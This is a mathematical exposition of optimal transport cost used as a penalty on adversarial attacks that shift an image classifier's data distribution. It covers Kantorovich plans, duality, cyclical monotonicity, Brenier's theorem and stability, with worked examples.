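# Optimal transport cost as a penalty on attacks that shift a classifier's data distribution

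## Attacks on a classifier as changes to its data distribution

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to its inputs that makes wrong predictions more frequent. Most research describes the change one input at a time. For example, an attacker alters a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign, and the classifier labels it as some other sign. The attack can also be described as replacing one probability distribution with another, because it changes how often each labelled photograph occurs. Optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest cost, assigns a cost to that replacement. When this cost is a penalty on the attacker, the attacker looks for the distribution that maximizes the classifier's errors minus the cost.

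### The classifier and its risk

Let x be an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and let y be its label, taken from a finite list. The clean distribution μ is the distribution of labelled inputs before any attack. For each label y, the measure μ_y gives the probability μ_y(A) that an input lies in the region A and has label y. The total mass of μ_y is therefore the frequency of label y, not 1.

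A classifier f assigns a label to every input, and its risk is its expected loss,

R(f,μ) = E[ℓ(f(X),Y)], with (X,Y) drawn from μ.

The loss ℓ will mostly be the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Many classifiers score each label and predict the one with the highest score. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie for the highest score as wrong. This is convenient because an attacker then only needs to move an input to the boundary between two labels, not past it. A probabilistic classifier instead gives each input x a probability f_y(x) for every label y and draws its prediction after the attack. If the true label is y, its loss is 1 − f_y(x), the chance of drawing a wrong label. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim,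 2022) lets the defender choose any such classifier.

### From one perturbed input to a new distribution

In the usual pointwise attack, the attacker sees a labelled input (x,y) and looks for a nearby x' that the classifier gets wrong. "Nearby" means within a fixed radius ε. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, give typical radii for the CIFAR collections of small colour images: 0.031 if ε limits the change to any single pixel value, and 0.4 to 0.8 if it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. If the attacker does the worst possible thing to every input, the expected loss is

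E[ sup ℓ(f(x'),Y) over all x' with d(X,x') ≤ ε ],

where d is the distance between inputs.

Now suppose the attacker decides in advance what to do with every labelled input. These decisions form a function φ, the transport map, which sends each clean input to exactly one attacked input. Since the attacker knows the true label, φ may treat the same image differently under different labels, and Pinot and colleagues accordingly use one map φ_y per label. Drawing inputs from μ and passing them through φ produces a new distribution, the push-forward φ#μ. Its definition is

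(φ#μ)(B) = μ(φ⁻¹(B)).

The probability that an attacked input lands in B is the probability, under the clean distribution, of the set of inputs that φ maps into B. These probabilities define the transported distribution ν, and R(f,ν) is the error rate of f under attack.

Suppose four equally likely inputs lie at 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 on a line, all with label 1, and a classifier predicts label 1 to the right of zero and label 2 to the left. The clean risk is 0. If φ moves the inputs at 0.2 and 0.5 to zero, where the scores tie, and leaves the other two in place, the push-forward has mass 1/2 at zero and 1/4 at each of 1 and 2. The risk under it is 1/2. For a finite dataset, the push-forward is always a copy of the dataset with its points moved. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) uses such copies to study how a model's predictions respond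 to controlled shifts.

The pointwise formula also has a technical problem, which is a reason to prefer maps or distributions. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that the worst loss within a ball may not be a measurable function of the ball's centre, in which case its expectation is undefined. Restricting the attacker to measurable maps is one way to avoid this. For the same radius, the risk under such maps is at most the risk when the attacker can randomise its moves, which is at most the risk when it can choose a nearby distribution directly. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019), makes the same distinction between "data perturbing" and "distribution perturbing" adversaries.

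### Monge's maps and Kantorovich's plans

The ground cost c(x,x') is the penalty for moving one unit of mass from x to x'. It is typically a distance or a power of a distance, with c(x,x) = 0 so that leaving an input unchanged adds no penalty. The total cost of changing μ into ν then depends on how much mass moves from each x to each x'.

Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for earthworks. Chapon (2025), in *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory*, retells it with a pile of sand and a hole to fill: every grain needs a destination, longer trips take more effort, and the aim is the least total effort. Monge's problem allows only maps, so it is

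minimise E[c(X,φ(X))] over all φ with φ#μ = ν.

Sometimes no such map exists. Léonard (2013), in *Optimal transport*, gives about the simplest possible example, in which μ has all its mass at one point a, and ν has half its mass at b and half at c. Any map φ sends a to a single point, so the push-forward of μ has all its mass at that point and cannot equal ν.

Leonid Kantorovich removed the obstacle in 1942 by letting mass split. A transport plan π is a joint distribution of a clean input X and an attacked input X' whose two marginals are μ and ν. In Léonard's example the plan puts probability 1/2 on the pair (a,b) and 1/2 on (a,c), and the price is the average of the ground costs of the two trips. The optimal transport cost is the least price over all plans:

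C(μ,ν) = inf E[c(X,X')] over all plans π from μ to ν.

A plan always exists between two probability distributions, since drawing X and X' independently gives one, and theorems in Cédric Villani's books guarantee a lowest-cost plan under mild conditions on c. Every map φ is also a plan, with X' = φ(X) with certainty, so C(μ,ν) is never higher than the value of Monge's problem. The two values are equal if μ and ν each consist of n equally weighted points, because, as Chapon shows, some one-to-one assignment then has a cost no higher than that of any plan that splits mass. The lowest-cost plan need not be unique. For example, if the two clean points are at opposite corners of a unit square, the two attacked points are at the other corners, and the ground cost is squared distance, then moving either clean point to either attacked point has a cost of 1, so every plan has a cost of 1.

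An attacker splits mass by randomising. For example, it might toss a coin to decide whether to replace input a with b or c. This helps when the attacker's total movement is limited and what remains is only enough to push part of a point's mass over the decision boundary. Le and colleagues built an attack that optimises how much of each data point's mass goes to each of several candidates. Earlier attacks moved all of a data point's mass to a single attacked point.

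If the ground cost is distance to the power p, with p at least 1, the p-th root of the optimal transport cost is the Wasserstein distance,

W_p(μ,ν) = C(μ,ν)^(1/p), with c(x,x') = d(x,x')^p.

Villani introduces these distances by imagining someone who must carry goods from producers to consumers, with each group spread over the map as a distribution. Letting p go to infinity gives W_∞, which depends on the longest trip rather than the average one. Pydi and Jog note that W_∞(μ,ν) ≤ ε exactly when some transport plan moves no mass further than ε, except on a set of probability zero. This condition expresses the pointwise radius as a relation between distributions.

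### The attacker's objective

The attacker chooses ν to achieve the penalised risk:

sup { R(f,ν) − λC(μ,ν) } over all distributions ν, with λ > 0.

R(f,ν) is the attacker's gain, the classifier's expected loss on the data it now receives. C(μ,ν) measures how far the data have moved, in the units of the ground cost c. The penalty weight λ converts those units into units of loss. For example, if c is a distance in centimetres and ℓ is the classification error, λ is the increase in error rate needed to offset one centimetre of average movement. The product λC(μ,ν) is the transport penalty.

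In the four-point example, with distance as the ground cost, the attack moves a quarter of the mass by 0.2 and another quarter by 0.5, so the transport cost is 0.175. At λ = 1, the attacker's gain minus the penalty is 0.5 − 0.175 = 0.325. At λ = 3, the same attack gives 0.5 − 0.525 = −0.025, which is worse than doing nothing. Moving only the input at 0.2 is still worthwhile at λ = 3, because the gain of 0.25 exceeds the penalty of 0.15.

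The attacker can always leave the distribution μ unchanged at zero transport cost, so the penalised risk is at least the clean risk R(f,μ). An attack ν that does no worse for the attacker than leaving μ unchanged satisfies λC(μ,ν) ≤ R(f,ν) − R(f,μ). Under the classification error the right-hand side is at most 1, so the transport cost of such an attack is at most 1/λ. The penalty therefore limits movement without a separate constraint, although it does not fix the amount of movement in advance.

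There is less agreement on what the penalty represents in practice. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, describe the ground cost only as the adversary's cost of perturbing one point into another. Pinot and colleagues interpret the penalty more concretely, as the attacker's limited computing resources or wish to avoid detection. They observe that an attacker who faces no penalty will perturb even inputs that are already misclassified or that no permitted change could flip. For a self-driving car, this would mean altering every image the camera might receive on any trip. They study two versions of the penalty. One penalizes the share of inputs moved, regardless of distance, to represent a limited number of queries to the classifier. The other penalizes the average distance moved.

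These readings are plausible as motivation, but they are not based on measurements. Pinot and colleagues do not estimate λ from the resources a real attack requires, and their experiments compare defences at fixed perturbation sizes. Their penalty also depends on the map the attacker actually uses, while C(μ,ν) is the minimum transport cost over all plans with the same result. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictitious adversary instead of a real attacker, and its transport cost expresses which shifts in the data a model should be prepared for.

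### Why the label stays put

The objective as written has a loophole. The distributions μ and ν describe labelled inputs, so "moving" a point could mean changing its label. If the ground cost looked only at x and x', the attacker could leave every image untouched, swap the labels, and turn a perfect classifier into one that is always wrong, for free. The standard repair is to make such moves infinitely expensive:

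cost of moving (x,y) to (x',y') = c(x,x') if y = y', and ∞ otherwise.

García Trillos and colleagues justify this by saying that in many applications the true label of a perturbed input is naturally the true label of the original: a stop sign with altered pixels is still a stop sign. They call it a modelling choice, and it is a less comfortable one for large perturbations, which can turn one object into another. It has two consequences. The attacker cannot alter how frequent each label is, since ν_y must have the same total mass as μ_y, and the transport cost splits into a sum over labels,

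C(μ,ν) = Σ_y C(μ_y,ν_y).

Infinite costs can encode other restrictions in the same way. Sinha and colleagues mention an attacker who can alter only a small region of an image. A fixed radius ε can also be encoded by setting c(x,x') to 0 when d(x,x') ≤ ε and to ∞ otherwise. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, note that with this cost the lowest risk a defender can guarantee is the same as in the pointwise problem. They also treat the smoother cost (d(x,x')/ε)^p, which approaches the fixed-radius cost as p grows.

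### The same penalty in different notations

Some papers omit λ because they absorb it into the ground cost. In the table, C uses the ground cost d(x,x')^p, except in the first row, where the choice of c is open.

| Work | Penalty as written there | Value of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | γ times W_c, for a general cost c | γ |
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | λ times the squared Wasserstein distance W_2² | λ, with p = 2 |
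| García Trillos and colleagues | transport cost with ground cost d^p/τ | 1/τ |
| Kim and Kwon | transport cost with ground cost (d/ε)^p | 1/ε^p |

A large γ thus means a weak attacker, while a large τ or ε means a strong one. Sinha and colleagues call W_c a Wasserstein distance, but they take no root, so their W_c is the optimal transport cost C. García Trillos and colleagues use λ for an auxiliary measure unrelated to the penalty weight.

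### Two other uses of optimal transport

The phrase "Wasserstein attack" often refers to an attack on a single image rather than on the data distribution. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat an image as a distribution, with brightness as the mass and pixels as the locations. The attacker may move brightness between pixels up to a limit on the transport cost. This differs from an ordinary limit on changes to pixel values. In their six-pixel example, shifting a pattern one pixel to the right changes some pixel values completely but moves each bit of mass only one step. Turning the whole image slightly greyer changes each value a little but moves mass halfway across the image. With a limit equivalent to moving 10% of the mass by one pixel, they cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

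Later work on pixel mass has mostly been about how accurately an algorithm can enforce that limit. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the approximate method of Wong and colleagues stops well short of the permitted distance, which weakens the attack. In *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Subramanyam objects that scaling every image to total mass 1 discards information, and allows the total to change instead. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that Wasserstein distance grows roughly in line with the size of common image changes, while Euclidean distance does not.

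Wong and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Sinha and colleagues, who transport the data distribution. In the data-distribution problem, an entire image is one point x, and probability moves between points. The two approaches are compatible, since a pixel-mass distance between images could serve as the ground cost c(x,x'), but limiting one kind of transport does not by itself limit the other.

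A third use compares the classes with each other. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) transport the inputs of one class onto those of the other, with zero cost for any pair that the attacker could make indistinguishable. They use the total cost to calculate the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack. Both of their distributions are clean, whereas C(μ,ν) compares the data before and after an attack.

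## What Villani's theory proves about transport costs

The attacker's objective, R(f,ν) − λC(μ,ν), contains a second optimisation problem, because C(μ,ν) is the least cost over all plans from μ to ν. To analyse the objective, we need to know that a plan achieves this minimum and how the minimum changes with ν. Cédric Villani set out the relevant theorems in two textbooks, *Topics in Optimal Transportation* (2003) and *Optimal Transport: Old and New* (2009). Trevisan (2026) recommends both as introductions to the standard theory.

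Villani works with distributions on Polish spaces. These are metric spaces that have no missing limit points and contain a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. Vectors of pixel values form such a space, with or without a label from a finite set attached to each. The theorems differ mainly in what they require of the ground cost c, which is non-negative in all of them.

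| Result | Number in the 2009 book | Condition on c |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a cheapest plan | Theorem 4.1 | lower semicontinuous |
| Convexity of the cost in the two distributions | Theorem 4.8 | lower semicontinuous |
| Duality between costs and prices | Theorem 5.10 (i) | lower semicontinuous |
| Equivalence of optimality and cyclical monotonicity | Theorem 5.10 (ii) | lower semicontinuous, never infinite |
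| Stability of optimal plans | Theorem 5.20 | continuous, never infinite |
| Measurable choice of optimal plans | Corollary 5.22 | continuous, never infinite |
| Meaning of convergence in W_p | Theorem 6.9 | distance to the power p |

In *Optimal transport, old and new* (Villani, 2006), a draft of the second book, Theorems 4.8, 5.10 and 5.20 appear as Theorems 4.7, 5.9 and 5.18.

Those theorems require a cost that is never infinite, so they don't apply directly when changing a label has infinite cost. We can instead apply them to one label at a time, after dividing μ_y and ν_y by their common total mass to turn them into probability distributions.

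### A cheapest plan exists

Theorem 4.1 guarantees that some plan attains the least expected cost, provided c is lower semicontinuous. *Optimal Couplings Exist* (Wiltzer, 2020) gives the book's full hypothesis, which also allows negative costs as long as c(x,x') ≥ a(x) + b(x') for upper semicontinuous, integrable functions a and b. A non-negative ground cost satisfies this bound with a = b = 0.

A lower semicontinuous function may jump down at a point but not up, so its value there never exceeds the limit of its values along a sequence approaching the point. Distances and their powers qualify because they are continuous. The fixed-radius cost also qualifies because at distance exactly ε it is 0, the lower of its two values. It would not qualify if the attacker had to stay strictly within ε. The infinite cost of changing a label does not break lower semicontinuity, since no sequence of inputs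 with one label approaches an input with another.

Without this condition, a minimum-cost plan may not exist. Let μ and ν both be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let c(x,x') be |x − x'| when x ≠ x' and 1 when x = x'. Shifting every point right by a small amount t > 0, and wrapping points that leave the interval round to its left end, has expected cost 2t(1 − t), which tends to 0 as t does. The infimum of the cost is therefore 0, but no plan attains it because c is always positive.

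Thorpe (2018), in *Introduction to Optimal Transport*, reproduces the proof from *Topics*, where the result is Proposition 2.1. The proof takes a sequence of plans whose costs approach the infimum. For any δ > 0, there are compact sets K and L that contain all but at most δ of the mass of μ and ν, respectively. Every plan from μ to ν then puts at most 2δ of its mass outside K × L, so mass cannot escape to infinity along the sequence. By Prokhorov's theorem, a subsequence converges weakly to a limit, meaning that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. The limit still has marginals μ and ν. Because c is lower semicontinuous, the limit's cost is no more than the infimum, so it is an optimal plan.

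This means C(μ,ν) is the transport cost of a specific plan that the attacker could carry out, randomising where necessary. The theorem does not give a best ν, because its proof relies on a fixed ν with almost all its mass in L.

### Mixing attacks never raises the average cost

Suppose an attacker is considering two transported distributions, ν and ν', and mixes them in proportions 1 − t and t. According to Theorem 4.8,

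C(μ, (1 − t)ν + tν') ≤ (1 − t)C(μ,ν) + tC(μ,ν').

The theorem also covers mixtures in which the first distribution varies, and mixtures of infinitely many pairs. (The 2006 draft has a stray exponent 1/p on the right-hand side, which its own proof does not produce.)

The inequality follows from mixing an optimal plan from μ to ν with an optimal plan from μ to ν', in the same proportions as ν and ν'. The result is a plan from μ to the mixed distribution, and its cost equals the right-hand side. Another plan may have a lower cost, so the optimal cost is at most the right-hand side.

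Mixing the distributions produced by two attacks can reduce the transport cost to zero. Let μ have half its mass at 0 and half at 1, with distance as the ground cost. One attack moves all the mass to 0, another moves it all to 1, and each has a transport cost of 1/2. An equal mixture of the two resulting distributions is μ itself, so the optimal plan moves nothing, even though choosing between the attacks by a coin toss would still move half the mass on average.

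The risk R(f,ν) is an average under ν, so the risk of a mixture is the same mixture of the risks. Subtracting a convex penalty from a linear gain leaves a concave function, so the attacker's objective J(ν) = R(f,ν) − λC(μ,ν) satisfies

J((1 − t)ν + tν') ≥ (1 − t)J(ν) + tJ(ν').

Because the objective is concave in ν, mixing even a little of a better distribution ν' into the current ν improves it. The same is not true of moving the inputs gradually. Take one clean input at 1, a classifier that errs at 0 and to the left of it, distance as the ground cost, and λ = 0.5. Sliding the whole input a short way towards 0 adds to the penalty without adding any error, so the objective falls at first. Sending a share t of the mass all the way to 0 adds t to the error and 0.5t to the penalty, so the objective rises from the start. An algorithm that moves an input in small steps can therefore get stuck even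 when the problem is concave in ν.

### Prices that certify a cost

We can show that C(μ,ν) is at most some number by finding one plan whose cost is no greater than that number. Showing that no plan has a lower cost requires a lower bound on the cost of every plan, which Kantorovich duality provides.

Villani explains the idea with bakeries and cafés. A consortium has to move bread from bakeries to cafés, and moving one unit from x to x' costs c(x,x'). A transport company offers to take over. It will buy bread at bakery x for u(x) and sell it at café x' for v(x'), so the consortium pays v(x') − u(x) per unit. The offer is competitive only if this never exceeds c(x,x'). In an attack, the clean inputs play the part of the bakeries and the attacked inputs that of the cafés. Part (i) of Theorem 5.10 equates the company's best possible takings with the least transport cost:

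C(μ,ν) = sup { E[v(X')] − E[u(X)] }, over all u and v with v(x') − u(x) ≤ c(x,x'),

where X has distribution μ and X' has distribution ν. *Topics* uses the opposite sign for the first function. Vodrahalli (2019), in *Geometry of Optimal Transport*, follows that book, so the constraint there has a sum of two functions in place of a difference.

One direction is easy to prove. Averaging the constraint over any plan shows that the revenue from competitive prices never exceeds the plan's cost. Any competitive prices therefore give a lower bound on C(μ,ν), and so an upper bound on the attacker's objective.

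The four-point attack from earlier, which moves the inputs at 0.2 and 0.5 to zero and leaves those at 1 and 2 in place, shows how a certificate works. That plan costs 0.175. The prices u(x) = −x and v(x') = −x' are competitive, because x − x' is never more than |x − x'|. The takings are the mean of the clean inputs minus the mean of the attacked ones, 0.925 − 0.75 = 0.175. The takings equal the plan's cost, so no cheaper plan exists.

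If the buying prices u are known, the highest competitive selling price at x' is the smallest value of u(x) + c(x,x') over all x. In turn, the lowest buying price at x is

u(x) = sup { v(x') − c(x,x') } over all x'.

A function u of this form is c-convex. Repeating these adjustments after the first round changes nothing, so finding the prices reduces to finding a single function. The formula also has the same form as the decision of an attacker at x, who weighs the value of each destination against the transport cost of reaching it.

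If c is a distance d, the c-convex functions are those that change by no more than d(x,x') between any two points x and x', and the two prices coincide. Duality then becomes the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula:

W_1(μ,ν) = sup { E[g(X)] − E[g(X')] }, over all g with |g(x) − g(x')| ≤ d(x,x').

Suppose that, for each label, moving an input changes the loss by at most L per unit of distance. Applying the formula to each label gives R(f,ν) − R(f,μ) ≤ L·C(μ,ν). If λ is at least L, the attacker cannot do better than leaving the data unchanged. This bound is useful for a probabilistic classifier whose probabilities vary gradually, but not for the classification error of an ordinary classifier, which has no finite L because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary.

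### Recognising a cheapest plan

A plan is not the cheapest if the attacker can reassign destinations and save money. Cyclical monotonicity is the absence of such savings. A set of pairs (x,x') is cyclically monotone for the cost c if every finite list of pairs from the set satisfies

Σ c(x_i,x'_i) ≤ Σ c(x_i,x'_{i+1}),

where the last starting point receives the first destination. A plan is cyclically monotone if all its mass lies on such a set.

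Suppose the clean inputs are at 0 and 1, and the attacked inputs are at 1 and 3. Under squared distance, sending 0 to 3 and leaving 1 in place costs 9. Sending 0 to 1 and 1 to 3 costs only 1 + 4 = 5, so the first assignment is not cyclically monotone. Under plain distance, both assignments cost 3, and both are cyclically monotone. Chapon shows that for squared distance on a line, the cheapest assignment of equally weighted points always keeps them in order.

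Part (ii) of Theorem 5.10 turns this into a complete test. If c is never infinite and C(μ,ν) is finite, the following conditions are equivalent:

- the plan is optimal;
- the plan is cyclically monotone;
- competitive prices exist for which v(x') − u(x) = c(x,x') on almost every pair the plan uses.

In *Primer on Optimal Transport*, Nutz (2025) compares the pairs of source and target points to roads. When the cost function c is continuous, any plan that uses only good roads is optimal, regardless of how much mass travels on each.

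The attacker can use the test on individual images. If an attack turns one stop sign into image A and another into image B, and exchanging A and B would lower the total cost, then the attack moves the images farther than it needs to. The exchange leaves ν unchanged, so the classifier makes exactly as many errors, provided the two original images have the same label.

The proof of Theorem 5.10 begins with n clean and n attacked points of equal weight. A cheapest plan between them must be cyclically monotone, since otherwise rerouting a little mass around a cycle would lower the cost. For general distributions and a continuous cost, Villani draws ever larger samples from μ and ν and takes a limit of the plans between the samples. The limit is again cyclically monotone. He then constructs prices from it. Fixing one pair (x_0,x'_0) that the plan uses, he defines u(x) as the supremum, over all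 finite chains of such pairs, of

[c(x_0,x'_0) − c(x_1,x'_0)] + … + [c(x_m,x'_m) − c(x,x'_m)].

By cyclical monotonicity, chains that return to x_0 cannot add up to more than zero, so u(x_0) = 0. With the matching v, the difference v − u equals c on every pair the plan uses, so the takings equal the cost. Duality extends to lower semicontinuous costs because each one is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous costs.

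### What goes wrong with infinite costs

Part (ii) applies only to finite costs, so it does not cover the fixed-radius attacker, whose cost is infinite beyond ε. *Optimal and Better Transport Plans* (2008) proves that one direction still holds when costs can be infinite. Every optimal plan with finite total cost is cyclically monotone, even if c is only Borel measurable, a much weaker condition than lower semicontinuity.

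A cyclically monotone plan can fail to be optimal. Bianchini and Caravenna (2010) describe a counterexample on the interval from 0 to 1 with its ends joined. Each point may stay in place or move by a fixed irrational distance α, and every other move has infinite cost. The plan that moves every point by α is cyclically monotone, even though leaving every point in place has a lower cost. No finite reassignment can improve the plan, because that would require a finite cycle of permitted moves, and repeated steps of an irrational length α never return to the start. Cyclical monotonicity may therefore not be enough to guarantee that a plan is optimal for a fixed-radius cost.

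Duality needs a cost function that is either lower semicontinuous or finite. *Duality for rectified Cost Functions* (2010) cites this as well known and adds that duality may fail otherwise. For example, suppose μ and ν are both uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and that moving left costs 0, staying costs 1, and moving right costs infinitely much. A plan with finite cost never moves mass to the right, and since μ and ν have the same mean, it cannot move any to the left either, so all the mass stays and the cost is 1. The most the company can earn is 0, because v(x') cannot exceed u(x) when x' is to the left of x, however slightly.

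Beiglböck, Léonard and Schachermayer, in *A General Duality Theorem for the Monge–Kantorovich Transport Problem*, close such gaps by letting the plan leave out a share ε of the mass and then shrinking ε to zero. In the example, leaving out the points below ε lets all the others shift left by ε at zero cost, so the relaxed cost is 0, which equals the dual value. For the costs in most attacks, there is no gap, because powers of a distance and closed fixed-radius costs are lower semicontinuous.

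### When the cheapest plan is a map

A deterministic attacker uses a map, but the theorems so far concern plans, which may split mass. Brenier's theorem gives conditions under which the optimal plan does not split mass. Suppose c(x,x') is the squared Euclidean distance, μ has a density, and μ and ν have finite second moments, meaning that the average squared length of a vector drawn from either one is finite. Then there is exactly one optimal plan, and it comes from a map T that is the gradient of a convex function.

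The argument expands the cost:

|x − x'|² = |x|² − 2x·x' + |x'|².

The averages of the first and last terms depend only on μ and ν, so a plan affects the cost only through x·x'. For that term, the price functions of the duality theorem become convex functions, and an optimal plan can send x only to a slope of such a function at x. Where the function is smooth, it has only one slope, so x has only one destination. A convex function has kinks only on a set of volume zero, which has no mass under a distribution with a density. The optimal map is unique because an equal mixture of two different optimal maps would be an optimal plan that splits mass, which the previous steps rule out.

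Suppose, for example, that the clean inputs are uniform between 0 and 2 and the decision boundary is at 0. An attack moves every input below 1 to the boundary and leaves the others alone, so its map is T(x) = 0 below 1 and T(x) = x above it. This map never decreases, so it is the slope of a convex function, and by Brenier's theorem it is the unique lowest-cost way to produce the attacked distribution ν. The cost is 1/6. Although the clean density is constant, the map jumps at x = 1, where the convex function has a kink. An optimal attack can therefore move neighbouring inputs by very different amounts.

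The theorem does not cover a finite data set, which has probability 1/n on each of n images and therefore no density. All the mass could sit on the kinks, where the argument allows several destinations. Each image is also an atom, a point with positive mass, which a map cannot split. If ν also consists of n equally weighted points, an optimal map still exists, by Chapon's assignment argument rather than Brenier's theorem.

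Ruling out atoms does not guarantee that an optimal map exists, either. In one of Villani's examples, the source is spread evenly over a vertical segment in the plane, and the target is spread evenly over two parallel segments, one unit to the left and one unit to the right. Under squared distance, the unique optimal plan sends half the mass at each point left and half right. No map can do this, although maps that send thin alternate slices left and right can come as close to the optimal cost as desired. The source in this example has no density in the plane, even though it has no atoms. Clean images that occupied only a thin surface in pixel space would raise the same problem. Splitting mass would then barely lower the cost, because a theorem of Pratelli that Villani cites shows that the infimum over maps equals the least cost over plans whenever the source has no atoms and the cost is continuous.

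Nutz reports comparable results for the costs |x − x'|^p with p greater than 1. Plain distance, the cost Monge used, is harder. An optimal map exists if μ has a density and both distributions have finite means, but there may be other optimal plans, including ones that split mass. Thorpe writes that Sudakov's 1979 proof that a map exists contained a mistake, and that Evans and Gangbo published the first correct proof in 1999, under stronger assumptions than squared distance needs.

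### Small changes in the distributions

An attacker rarely knows μ exactly, and training keeps changing the classifier, and therefore the target ν. Theorem 5.20 describes how optimal plans behave under such changes. Suppose μ_k converges weakly to μ and ν_k to ν, and let π_k be an optimal plan from μ_k to ν_k. If c is continuous and finite, and the transport costs of the plans π_k stay bounded, then some subsequence of these plans converges to an optimal plan from μ to ν. The ground cost may also vary with k, as long as it converges uniformly to c.

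The proof uses two steps from earlier results. The plans cannot lose mass to infinity, so a subsequence has a limit. Each plan is cyclically monotone, and because c is continuous, the limit is too. The limit is therefore optimal by Theorem 5.10.

The word "subsequence" is necessary because the cheapest plans may not converge even when the attacked points do. Suppose the clean points are (0,0) and (1,1), and the cost is squared distance. One attacked point is at (0,1), and the other is at (1 + 1/k, 0) for even k and (1 − 1/k, 0) for odd k. The cheapest plan sends (1,1) to the moving point when k is even and to (0,1) when k is odd, so it keeps switching as k grows. In the limit, the points form the unit square described earlier, where both assignments are optimal. The plans for even k and those for odd k therefore each converge to a cheapest plan, as the theorem requires.

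Continuity of c also matters, because without it the transport cost can jump. Suppose c is 1 for any movement and 0 for staying put, so the penalty is the share of inputs moved. This c is lower semicontinuous, so an optimal plan exists. But if μ has all its mass at 0 and ν_k has all its mass at 1/k, the transport cost is 1 for every k, even though ν_k converges to μ and the transport cost from μ to itself is 0. An attacker therefore incurs the full penalty even for an imperceptible change.

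Convergence requires more care for optimal maps than for optimal plans. The 2006 draft claimed that optimal maps also converge when the source distribution varies, provided the limiting plan is unique. Villani (2008), *Optimal transport, old and new*, a later version of the notes, credits B. Schulte with a corrected statement, now Corollary 5.23, and repairs a proof that had relied on the faulty one. Finite samples illustrate the difficulty. The uniform distribution on an interval is the limit of distributions on finer and finer grids of fractions. The limiting map T can take any values on the fractions, because the uniform distribution gives them probability zero, so comparing T with the maps on the grids is meaningless.

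Corollary 5.22 covers the case where μ and ν depend measurably on a parameter, such as the random draw of a training set. If c is continuous and never infinite, one can choose an optimal plan for each parameter value so that the plan also depends measurably on the parameter. Expectations over the parameter are then well defined. The proof uses stability to show that the optimal plans for each parameter value form a compact set, then applies a general theorem on selecting one element from each set. Mixing infinitely many plans, as in Theorem 4.8, requires such a measurable selection.

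A continuous choice of optimal plan does not always exist. In the square example, the only optimal assignment jumps as the moving point passes through (1,0). Other papers extend the measurability result. Zhang (2010), in *Stochastic Monge-Kantorovich Problem and its Duality*, uses a measurable selection theorem to obtain optimal plans for random distributions. *Kantorovich problems and conditional measures depending on a parameter* (2019) allows lower semicontinuous costs, under a condition on the parameter space. *Measurability of optimal transportation and strong coupling of martingale measures* treats transport maps and obtains a single function that is jointly measurable in the parameter and the input, up to sets of probability zero.

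These results do not solve the measurability problem that Pydi and Jog found in the pointwise attack, because Corollary 5.22 covers selecting an optimal plan between two known distributions, and the pointwise attacker has to select a worst destination x' for every clean input x.

### What a small Wasserstein distance means

Let the cost be d^p, with p at least 1, and suppose that ν_k and ν have finite p-th moments, where the p-th moment is the average of the p-th power of the distance to some fixed point. By Theorem 6.9, W_p(ν_k,ν) tends to zero exactly when ν_k converges weakly to ν and the p-th moment of ν_k converges to that of ν.

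The second condition can fail when a small amount of mass travels far. Let ν_k have mass 1 − 1/k at zero and mass 1/k at the point k. For large k, the average of any bounded continuous function under ν_k is close to its value at zero, so ν_k converges weakly to a point mass at zero. But the W_1 distance between ν_k and that point mass stays at 1, because a share 1/k of the mass travels a distance k. With squared distance, the transport cost is k and grows without limit. A transport penalty can therefore be large for an attack that changes very few inputs.

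To prove that the two conditions are sufficient, Villani takes optimal plans from ν_k to ν and applies the stability theorem. Their limit is an optimal plan from ν to itself, which leaves every point in place. The average distance moved within any bounded region therefore tends to zero, and convergence of the moments makes the contribution from mass far away small.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so distances between images are bounded and the moment condition always holds. Convergence in W_p is then the same as weak convergence, but the classification error can still be discontinuous. Suppose the decision boundary is at zero, ties count as errors, and all the probability is on one input at 1/k, on the correct side of the boundary. The classifier is right for every k but wrong in the limit, so the error rate jumps from 0 to 1 even though the transport cost to the limit tends to zero.

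### The attacker's choice of the second distribution

Apart from one result in the chapter on duality, these theorems take both μ and ν as given. The attacker knows μ and has to choose ν. The exception, a theorem on what Villani calls transport inequalities, lets one distribution range over all possibilities and characterises when C stays below a given convex function. An attack requires a bound from the other side. To show that the penalised risk is at most r, one has to show that

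C(μ,ν) ≥ (R(f,ν) − r)/λ for every ν.

The existence of a best attack also needs a separate argument, since a sequence of ever better choices of ν might lose mass to infinity. Any worthwhile attack has a transport cost of at most 1/λ, so with cost d^p, at most a share 1/(λr^p) of the mass can travel further than r. For vectors of pixel values, this restores the compactness behind Theorem 4.1. If the scores are continuous and ties count as wrong, the error rate cannot drop in the limit and the transport cost cannot rise, so a best ν exists. If ties counted as right, there might be no best attack, because an attacker who had to cross the boundary could always lower the transport cost slightly by stopping closer to it.

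The remaining step is to find that ν. Since C(μ,ν) is already a minimum over plans, the attacker can choose the plan and the distribution together, by maximising

E[ℓ(f(X'),Y) − λc(X,X')]

over all joint distributions in which the clean inputs have distribution μ and keep their labels. With ν free, the clean inputs no longer compete for a fixed supply of destinations, and the attacker can look for the best destination of each one separately.

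## Paying for the map or for the optimal transport

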